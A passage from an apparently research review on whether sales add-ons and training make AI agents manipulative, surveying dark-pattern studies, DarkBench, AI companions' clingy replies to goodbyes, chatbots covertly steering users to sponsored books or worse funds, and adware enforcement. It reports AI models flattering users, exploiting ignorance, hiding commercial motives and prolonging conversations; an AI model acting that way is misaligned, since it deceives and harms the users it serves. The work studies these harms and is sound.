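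Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. Among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, the share the model cleared rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 among those who didn't ask. When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly gave approval only to users who wanted it, as in the 2024 study. Because the test posts were all about personal disputes, the results are better evidence that the behavior spreads between people than that it spreads between tasks.

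Bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions less reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent spread in only 2 of 12 open models. The spread appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behaviour varied less across subjects than across kinds of task. The study did not involve selling, but its finding suggests that a model trained to push hotels might also push insurance and still summarise a contract honestly.

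These findings apply directly to adapters, and to a business that trains its own assistant on sales or ratings. An adapter like El and Zou's takes only one or two hours to train on a single high-end processor. The findings do not show that an ordinary skill, which does not change the model's weights, will have the same effect. But a skill's author may face similar pressure. An author who tries several wordings and keeps the one that earns the most commission is doing something like rejection fine-tuning by hand, and may end up with misleading text without intending to.

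### What text alone does to other tasks

Text can change how some models answer unrelated questions, even without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models examples of reckless advice about money or sports and then asked about other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers about 30 points more often when the advice appeared as behaviour to continue than when it appeared in documents to consult. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

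A skill resembles the first arrangement because it tells the agent how to behave. However, harmless examples had no such effect, so a sales skill that asks for nothing dishonest may do little to change the agent's character. The study also suggests that a skill would have little effect on the conversation after it is removed, because the reckless advice had almost no effect when it appeared as the model's own earlier replies without an instruction to continue in the same style.

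Assigned roles can also change how well an agent works. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) told three models that are now old to adopt a gender, origin, religion or profession irrelevant to their tasks. DeepSeek-V3's success at a card game fell from 71.2% to 45.0% in the worst case. Scores on a shopping task changed little, by at most about three points for roles based on race or origin. These tests measured competence, not candour, and the two can change separately. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), four personas had similar accuracy on neutral questions, but the most sycophantic one changed its answers particularly quickly when a user kept insisting on something false.

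Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent about one subject affects its later work on another. They argued with an agent about a topic such as online privacy, then gave it unrelated web research. On average, it spent 96 seconds and visited 2.4 websites, compared with 61 seconds and 2.1 websites after a neutral conversation. But with no earlier conversation, it spent 83 seconds and visited 2.5 websites, which is closer to the result after the argument. The effect was similar whether or not the agent had changed its stated view. These results show that earlier conversation affects an agent's work, but they give little reason to think the agent acquired a lasting disposition.

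The most relevant evidence comes from studies of skills unrelated to selling. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on office tasks. Across all comparisons, adding skills fixed 553 failures and caused 324 new ones. Some results changed even though the agent never opened a skill. In one task about customs duties, an agent answered correctly without skills but gave the same wrong answer with each of three skill collections installed. Tank and Nama attribute this to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the skill descriptions. They ran each task only once per condition, so chance may explain some of the changes. *EconSkills* (2026) found that suggesting the nearest available skill lowered success from 16.7% to 11.4% on tasks that no skill directly matched.

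So the description of a sales skill could affect work unrelated to sales. But these studies measured only whether results were correct, so they don't show whether the agent would become less candid or more pushy.

### The missing experiment

Studies of sales agents haven't shown whether selling changes how a model behaves in other work. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which reports the Javo trial, compared GPT-5.2 with a model trained on commercial conversations. Its coders looked for sales behaviours, such as handling objections and proposing a next step, but not for changes in other work.

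Tank and Nama recommend comparing an agent with no skills, with only the skills' descriptions, and with the complete skills. A test of spill-over could extend this comparison to all three depths of change, using an open model so that researchers can also alter its weights.

| Condition | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| No skill | The agent's usual behaviour |
| A hotel-search skill of equal length, without sales instructions | The effect of any added text |
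| The sales skill's description only | The effect of text that is always in the prompt |
| The whole sales skill, after the agent has used it for a booking | The full effect of the text |
| The same, but with the skill removed and a new session started with the old memory | Anything that outlasts removal |
| No skill, but an adapter trained on successful sales pitches | The effect of changed weights |

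The adapter would need its own control, a second adapter trained on accurate product descriptions without regard to sales. A parallel set of conditions would use a skill with instructions for the agent to keep people talking.

After each condition, the agent would do tasks that don't involve selling. To measure candour, researchers could give it a tool that fails and check whether it reports the failure. To measure deference, they could reuse the Reddit posts and calculate $d'$ and $c$. To measure pressure, they could count unrequested suggestions, false urgency and attempts to prolong a conversation after the user says goodbye, perhaps using prompts from DarkBench, a test of manipulative chatbot behaviour. They should also measure accuracy, because a confused agent may look evasive.

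The main result would be the difference between the sales skill and the neutral skill on this unrelated work. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unreported failures from 30% to 35%. They would also need to repeat the test on several models, keep the judges from knowing which skill was installed, and include a skill that openly orders deception to confirm that the measures can detect deception.

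If candour fell only while the skill was installed, users could restore it by removing the skill. If candour stayed low in the new session, they would also have to clean up the agent's memory. If only the adapter had an effect, results like those in *Moloch's Bargain* would justify scrutinising trained sales models, but not assuming that a text file changes an agent's character.

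## Dark-pattern research, from web pages to conversation

To test whether a sales skill makes an agent pushier, researchers need a way to recognise pushiness. Much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from research on websites. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull began cataloguing tricks that lead people into purchases and subscriptions they never intended, which he named dark patterns. Brignull's website, Deceptive Design, now uses the term "deceptive patterns", as in *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*.

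Brignull's list worked by example. Under "bait and switch", for instance, a person sets out to do one thing and something else happens. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues grouped the examples into broader categories such as nagging and obstruction. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, then added five questions about how a design affects a choice:

- Does it make one option harder to choose than another (asymmetric)?
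- Does it hide its effect on the person choosing (covert)?
- Does it create a false belief (deceptive)?
- Does it conceal or delay information the person needs (information hiding)?
- Does it take options away (restrictive)?

Researchers still don't agree on how to define dark patterns. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed 20 papers and found that some define them by the designer's intention, others by how they work or the harm they do.

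### Six patterns on a screen and in speech

Six of the patterns matter most for agents that sell. The spoken versions below are invented examples involving the traveller who wants a room in Ghent.

| Pattern | On a screen | From an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | A countdown timer restarts when it reaches zero | "That rate will be gone by tonight", with no evidence for it |
| Obstruction | Customers join online but must telephone to cancel | Asked to cancel, it wants a reason, offers a discount, then asks if she is sure |
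| Nagging | A pop-up returns after the user closes it | It suggests breakfast for the third time after two refusals |
| Hidden costs | A handling fee appears on the last page | It quotes 90 euros and mentions a cleaning fee only when she is about to pay |
| Disguised advertising | An advertisement looks like a search result | "I'd take this one", without mentioning the commission |
| Confirm-shaming | The button for refusing reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" | "I can book the cheaper room, if sleeping well isn't a priority" |

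Obstruction may change the most when dark patterns move from web pages to agents. A website obstructs people by adding visible steps. An agent handling a cancellation can obstruct it by working slowly or badly, and the user may see only a polite message that the request is in progress.

Disguised advertising has a precedent on social media. Mathur and other colleagues had earlier found that most affiliate marketers on YouTube and Pinterest did not disclose their affiliate relationships.

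Agents can also fall for dark patterns. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), earlier experiments showed agents following them on test websites. Shopping through an agent therefore doesn't necessarily protect a user from tactics such as countdown timers.

### The 2019 crawl

Mathur and colleagues built a program that went through shopping sites, opening product pages, adding items to a cart and going to the checkout. It covered about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 popular English-language sites. The researchers used software to sort the collected text into 10,277 groups of similar phrases, then searched those groups for dark patterns.

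"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of the sites examined. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), notices about other shoppers' activity (313) and confirm-shaming (169). It also found 31 sites that made subscriptions hard to cancel and five that revealed extra charges at the last moment. These are minimum figures because the method relied on text and covered only pages leading to a purchase.

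To find out which messages were false, the researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days. They judged 157 of the 393 timers deceptive because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer continued after time ran out. They could prove only 17 of the low-stock messages false. Eight of the 17 sites showing those messages got their invented stock levels from third-party code, including popular plug-ins for the shop-building platform Shopify.

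The researchers also traced the notices about other shoppers, such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system", to 22 outside suppliers, whose code was on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Many of these suppliers also offered urgency and scarcity messages. Some openly advertised deception. One had a page called "Fake it till you make it", and another promised that its plug-in would "create fake orders of the selected products". Shopify temporarily removed a plug-in made by the most widely used supplier, Beeketing, as part of a crackdown on deceptive practices.

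These plug-ins are a close forerunner of case B, in which a merchant installs a sales add-on in its own assistant. A specialist writes the tactic once, many shops install it, and shoppers see only the shop's name. The researchers could prove some of the deception by reading code that ran in the browser, which used random number generators to produce the figures. But a skill with the instruction "create urgency" contains no false figure to find, and the model may invent one in some conversations and not in others.

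### Mild and aggressive designs

The crawl measured how common dark patterns were, but not whether they worked. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested this by offering people a data-protection service at the end of an online survey about privacy. The service was free at first and then billed monthly.

A control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design recommended accepting, put the refusal behind a button for other options, and made people who refused confirm that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive design also made them wait through screens of information about identity theft and answer a confusing final question.

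About 11% of the control group accepted, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild design and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. Tripling the monthly price made no significant difference. Only the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, so a company could use the mild one to more than double its sign-ups with little harm to its reputation. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective.

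### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. They wrote 660 prompts, partly with the help of language models, to provoke six kinds of behaviour. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three models then judged whether each reply showed the behaviour its prompt was meant to provoke.

The table gives the share of replies that did. Each company's figures are simple averages of the published rates for its models, except Meta's, which come from a single model, Llama 3 70B.

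| Behaviour (models from 2022–2024) | All | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase | 79% | 79% | 93% | 64% | 90% | 84% |
| User retention: trying to form a friendship with the user | 77% | 64% | 84% | 80% | 97% | 79% |
| Harmful generation: producing dangerous or misleading material | 55% | 23% | 46% | 76% | 68% | 86% |
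| Anthropomorphization: presenting itself as a person | 35% | 10% | 47% | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Brand bias: favouring its maker's products | 29% | 19% | 32% | 52% | 26% | 5% |
| Sycophancy: reinforcing a user's false beliefs | 13% | 3% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 28% |
| Average of the six | 48% | 33% | 52% | 53% | 61% | 58% |

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% average does not show how often such patterns occur in ordinary conversations. The average also depends on what counts as a dark pattern. In one retention prompt, a lonely user describes a terrible day and asks the model to be a friend for a while. A warm reply could count as a dark pattern, although many people would consider it kind.

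Kran and colleagues had three people label 1,680 replies and compared their labels with the models' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For sneaking, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's 72% of the time, and chance would have produced about 52%, so $\kappa = 0.20/0.48$, or about 0.42, which is only moderate agreement. Across the three judges, kappa was 0.90 or higher for harmful generation but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking and brand bias, two of the categories closest to selling, so the rates for those two are less certain.

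The models tested also differ from an agent with a sales add-on. Kran and colleagues tested models without tools, and looked for bias towards the model's own maker rather than an outside sponsor. They note that confirm-shaming, which they did not test, may be common in models built to push subscriptions.

### Newer benchmarks

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nearly 40 models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average rate was about 28% in both languages. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the lowest rate, at 12% in English, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%. The lower average doesn't prove that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges also changed.

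Replies that presented the model as a person fell to between 2% and 4%, while replies that tried to retain the user stayed between 72% and 75%. Companies may have trained their models to say that they are machines without making the models less likely to try to retain users.

One new category, "asymmetry abuse", comes close to case C. It covers a model exploiting a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Models did this in 17.8% of the tests, apparently without a sales instruction, which an add-on could supply.

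These benchmarks score single replies, so they can miss tactics that build up over several turns, such as nagging. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) instead ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten leading models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harm, which covered far more than manipulation, including advice about health, learning and safety.

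*CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 conversations with 13 models. The study also changed the models' stated objectives and concluded that prompts could help defend against manipulation. If a prompt can reduce manipulation by changing the objective, an add-on's text might increase it in the same way.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps give users a character to talk to as a friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these characters say when a user tries to leave.

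The researchers first had GPT-4o play a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They recorded each app's reply to the goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing, and none of its replies used emotional manipulation.

The audit can't show who was responsible for the replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a clingy reply could come from the creator's instructions, the company's training or both. Investigators would face the same problem with an add-on.

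The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who each talked for 15 minutes to a companion based on GPT-4. When participants said goodbye, as instructed, the companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and they could then leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

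| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 s | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 s | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 s | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 s | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 s | 48 |
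| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 s | 70 |

All five replies kept people talking longer. The largest effect in the paper's summary was up to 14 times the engagement, measured by the number of messages after the hook. Time spent rose about sixfold, but that was only 82 extra seconds.

The hook kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay out of enjoyment. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and many kept replying out of politeness. In a third experiment, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

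The forceful replies made people much more likely to say they would leave the app, but the hook, which kept them longest, did not. This matches the earlier finding about mild web designs. A company that keeps whatever raises engagement without driving users away would end up using hooks rather than forceful replies, and users' complaints would provide little evidence of them.

The experiment is a limited guide to real use. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and the people who rated the app had only read about a fictional company.

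### Where persuasion ends

Most salesmanship is harmless, and some is useful. A good salesperson asks what the customer needs, shows the product at its best and mentions that the offer ends on Friday. Customers expect this and make allowances for it. A seller who adapts to each customer may also serve them better than a web page that is the same for everyone. According to Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, sceptics of new laws argue that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves.

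Mathur and colleagues accept part of this argument. They excluded most features that encourage impulse buying, such as extra photographs or free returns, because these don't subvert anyone's decision. But they counted every countdown timer, including any with a real deadline. If they had counted only proven deceptions, the number of sites would have fallen from 1,254 to 183, or less than 2% of the sites studied. Even 183 is a minimum, since the researchers could not check many of the messages.

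The argument for salesmanship assumes that customers know someone is selling to them and can easily refuse. In case C, the traveller mistakes a sales pitch for her own assistant's advice, so she can't discount it. Being able to refuse may also protect people less than it seems to. The mild offer in the privacy survey more than doubled acceptance, even though people could refuse it with a few extra clicks.

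Lies are easy to judge. For true statements, one useful test is whether the tactic would still work if the speaker explained it. "Only two rooms are left" passes if it is true and the listener needs a room, because the explanation would also give her a reason to hurry. The companion's hook probably fails, because few people would stay after hearing that the character had nothing particular to add and only wanted to delay them. Participants rated even the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, although it didn't make them want to leave the app.

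The test doesn't measure how much harm a tactic does. Losing 50 euros on every hotel booking is a significant harm, unlike losing 82 seconds.

### A speaker who adapts

Many visitors to a web page see the same countdown timer, so researchers can record such timers, count them and check them again later. An assistant can write a different appeal for each user. It might tell a nervous traveller that a partner's hotel is on a safe street, and tell a lonely one that the staff are friendly. Both statements may be true, and neither matches an entry on Brignull's list of dark patterns.

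Researchers have therefore begun to classify conversational tactics by what they influence. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divides them into manipulation of beliefs, of engagement and of decisions. The five questions from the 2019 crawl also work well for conversation, because they concern how a tactic affects a choice rather than how a button looks. But they don't cover whether the speaker chose the appeal to exploit a particular person's weakness.

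To answer that, an auditor could compare conversations with different kinds of user. Let $t$ be a tactic, $v$ a vulnerable user, $v'$ a user who is otherwise similar, and $s$ the add-on. The add-on's effect on targeting is

$$\big[P(t \mid v, s) - P(t \mid v', s)\big] - \big[P(t \mid v, \varnothing) - P(t \mid v', \varnothing)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the agent has no add-on. Suppose an agent with the hotel skill brings up crime with 60% of nervous travellers and 10% of others, and without the skill it does so with 35% and 10%. The skill has then increased targeting by $50 - 25 = 25$ percentage points. The subtraction matters because a good adviser also mentions safety more often to people who worry about it. The auditor would still have to check whether the nervous travellers ended up with worse or more expensive rooms.

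Someone also has to recognise the tactic in thousands of transcripts, and language models are not fully reliable at this. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 detect manipulative text. The models scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, and were consistently weak at spotting patterns that undermine a person's autonomy.

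## What shoppers notice when a chatbot promotes products

Shoppers often miss manipulation in their own conversations with chatbots, as language models often do when reading transcripts. The most detailed evidence on shoppers comes from two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book to keep.

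### Choosing a book

Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot looked up five books at a time and showed them in a row that users could swipe through. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or cheaper on average than the rest, and a person unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

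The researchers compared five forms of promotion. The last column gives a score for how well participants detected it, explained below.

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement: sponsored books at the top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement: sponsored book first in the row, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion: instructions to persuade users to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
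| Active persuasion with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion: instructions to persuade users without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, which means about one participant in three chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion. The results did not differ significantly between the five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

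An add-on that only attaches affiliate links, or lists a partner's hotel first, resembles the placement conditions. A skill that tells the agent to talk its user into the partner's hotel gives it the kind of instruction that more than doubled the rate in this experiment. But the placement conditions were mild, because participants could still see the other books and chose for themselves. The result therefore doesn't apply to a server that hides the cheaper room, or to an agent that chooses for its user and is influenced by the order of a list.

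### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. Under active persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and linked them to the user's tastes 65 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Provably false claims in a sponsored book's favour were only 3 points more common.

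The chatbots also presented unsponsored books less favorably. They added caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book. With the other tactics held equal, participants were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it treated both alike. The models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. Nearly every conversation included extra praise for sponsored books, so the effect of that praise is hard to estimate.

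When told to hide their intent, the chatbots toned all this down. The difference in length fell to 29 words, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Concealment therefore reduced the seller's influence. The concealed version added 13.8 points to the rate for chat placement, about 40% of what active persuasion had added.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. If a participant named $n$ books, of which $k$ were sponsored, the score was

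$$d = \begin{cases} k/n & \text{if the participant reported bias,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average score is the share of people who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy. Under active persuasion, 22.3% reported bias and their accuracy was 80.1%, which gives $0.223 \times 0.801 \approx 0.179$. The score was low mainly because most people noticed no bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. With concealment, 14.6% reported bias and their accuracy was 68.0%.

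The published scores also imply that about one person in ten reported bias in the placement conditions, where participants' guesses about the books were close to chance. Some of the reports of bias under persuasion may therefore reflect general suspicion.

The score is generous in one respect, because a participant who named one sponsored book and missed several others still got full marks. It is harder to interpret when the books carried labels, because the question was about bias, and anyone who read every label but still thought the advice was fair scored zero. The score of 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of people overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

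Compared with chat placement, active persuasion changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 people, but only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among those whose choices changed, at least 12 in 100 were influenced without reporting bias. The same calculation gives no minimum for concealed persuasion, because the share who reported bias was slightly larger than the change in choices.

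### The book or a dollar

The researchers then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five conditions. After the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and identified the sponsored books, participants chose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points with search, which was not a significant drop. Under active persuasion, the share fell from about 38% to about 33%, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up.

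Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The results suggest that participants did not value the books much less when a chatbot had promoted them, but this is weak evidence that the persuasion was harmless. The offer showed only whether participants valued a book at more than a dollar, not whether they would have preferred the one they would otherwise have chosen. They also answered soon after the sales pitch, when its effect may have been strongest.

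Participants had little to lose by choosing a promoted book. The books all came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, the promoted ones were picked at random, and nobody paid for the book they chose. In the hotel example, by contrast, the traveller pays 50 euros more for a room that suits her no better.

The drop after the debriefing does not measure harm either, because some people may have given up a book they wanted out of resentment at the manipulation. Satisfaction is an equally poor measure, because participants enjoyed using the chatbots more than the search page but were no more confident that their book suited them.

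### When the promoted product is worse

Measuring harm is easier when a choice has a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Each fund took a fixed commission $\beta$ from every payment $x$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the final balance. The investor received

$$R = (x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\,G,$$

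where $G$ is the growth of the index over all the payments and is the same for both funds. The fund with the larger $(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)$ therefore pays more whatever the market does.

Which fund is better depends on how much someone invests. Suppose fund A charges $1 per payment and 5% at the end, while fund B charges $4 and 1%. For payments of $100, A leaves $99 \times 0.95 = 94.05$ dollars before growth and B leaves $96 \times 0.99 = 95.04$, so B is better. For payments of $50, A is better, leaving $46.55 against B's $45.54. The calculation is short, but many people would get it wrong without help.

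Without advice, about 64% of participants chose the better fund, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised this to about 87% when its instructions favoured the better fund, and lowered it to about 34% when they favoured the worse one. Participants who chose the worse fund accepted a product that was certain to pay them less, a clear loss that the book experiment could not show. The increase to 87% also shows that a persuasive assistant can protect people from mistakes if it is given the right aim.

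Human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, also steered people, but less effectively. When both promoted the worse fund, a chatbot presented as the bank's own lowered the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than the human advisers did. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants. People who reported working as financial advisers steered investors more effectively, but still less effectively than the chatbot.

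### Labels and visible motives

The bank's chatbot was no less influential than a neutral one, even though participants knew the bank had a financial interest in their choice. The labels and warning in the book experiment also had little apparent effect. They lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Labels may help somewhat, though more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. In some of these conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

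Disclosure has a clearer effect on what people think of a chatbot. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their conversations and worked relevant products into its answers. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. They rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, although inserting ads slightly lowered the model's scores on some standard tests. Naming a specific product may make an answer seem more useful, even if the product is a poor choice.

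Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Many saw the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Participants found the labelled version less trustworthy and more intrusive, and once they knew about the ads, they described the practice as manipulative. Few clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about its advertising. Asking can't reveal a commission that the agent's context doesn't mention.

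A company that judged unlabelled ads by users' ratings alone would tend to put them where they are hard to tell from advice. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. They preferred the ad late in the answer when it had no label, and after the answer when it was labelled "Sponsored". The study measured stated preferences, not purchases.

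Tannenbaum, Farmer and Harding (2026) report in *Artificial persuasion* that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce how much people will pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to those recommended by a human. Hwang, Lee and Yoon found an apparently opposite effect in five experiments in *Something Smells Fishy*. When a sales pitch was obvious, consumers found an AI assistant more credible than a human one because they thought it less likely to have hidden motives.

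Both findings could be true. People may trust an AI until someone points out who profits from its advice. But the fund experiment shows that revealing the motive does not always protect people, perhaps because participants had no easy way to check the chatbot's arguments.

### Books and political views

Covert persuasion worked far less well on a political question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

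Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The studies of books and opinions use different scales, so it is safer to compare the covert and more open versions within each study. Concealed persuasion about books had about 40% of the effect of active persuasion, while covert persuasion about basic income had less than 10% of the effect of the open conversation.

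One reason is that a shopper has already asked what to choose, so every recommendation gives the chatbot a chance to promote something. By contrast, the political chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. An earlier test in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, and instructing the chatbot to present social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the eight-week effect.

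The scarcity of openings for covert arguments can't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about something else may not be very persuasive.

The decisions also differ. Someone with no favourite among several unfamiliar books can take the chatbot's suggestion without changing their mind. The political chatbot usually had to argue against a view the person already held, even though the researchers had picked a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions.

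Timing may also matter, since a shopper chooses soon after the pitch, from options the chatbot supplied, while voters have other sources of information and may answer a survey weeks later. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations included an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. But these people used the chatbot differently from the rest, so the comparison doesn't establish that the effect faded.

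An add-on that responds when its user asks what to buy would work under conditions like those in the book experiment. One that mentions a product during unrelated tasks would be more like the political chatbot and might put users off. People who used the covert version rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Larger purchases and familiar assistants

None of these experiments shows how people spend large amounts of their own money. Someone buying a sofa would probably compare prices and read reviews, which could weaken a chatbot's influence. In the book experiment, the researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere and banned them from using other AI tools. But a real seller would try to match products to shoppers instead of promoting books at random, which could make the chatbot more persuasive.

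The effect of repeated exposure to sales advice is also untested. The book experiment took about 11 minutes, including the surveys. Over several months, people might learn to recognise which products a chatbot promotes, or good advice on small purchases might make them less careful about a large one. The political study lasted longer, and participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks. But the study was not about shopping, and it did not test whether familiarity made participants easier to persuade.

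The largest gap in the evidence concerns assistants that users already trust. Participants in the book experiment encountered the chatbot in a study and had no reason to think it was acting on their behalf. A traveller's own assistant may have stored her budget and details of her last trip, and may have given her useful advice before. That history could make her more likely to accept its choice of hotel, or help her notice when its advice changes after she installs an add-on.

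## Earlier cases on adware, paid rankings and manipulative design

Long before AI agents, people installed free programs that turned out to be designed to sell them things. Regulators had to decide whether to blame the program's maker, the firms that spread it or the company that had put it on the computer. Most of these cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

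Companies settled nearly all the FTC cases below, so the settlements show what the FTC was prepared to allege and what companies would accept, but not what a court would have decided. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak complained in the Federal Register (2024) that settlements let the FTC advance theories a court would probably reject.

### Adware spread by distributors

Adware from the company Zango tracked what people did online and opened related pop-up ads. According to the FTC, it was installed on American computers more than 70 million times and showed 6.9 billion ads, or nearly 100 per installation. Zango often relied on distributors to install it, and they recruited distributors of their own. Many offered free games and screensavers without disclosing the bundled adware, and some installed it through security holes in browsers.

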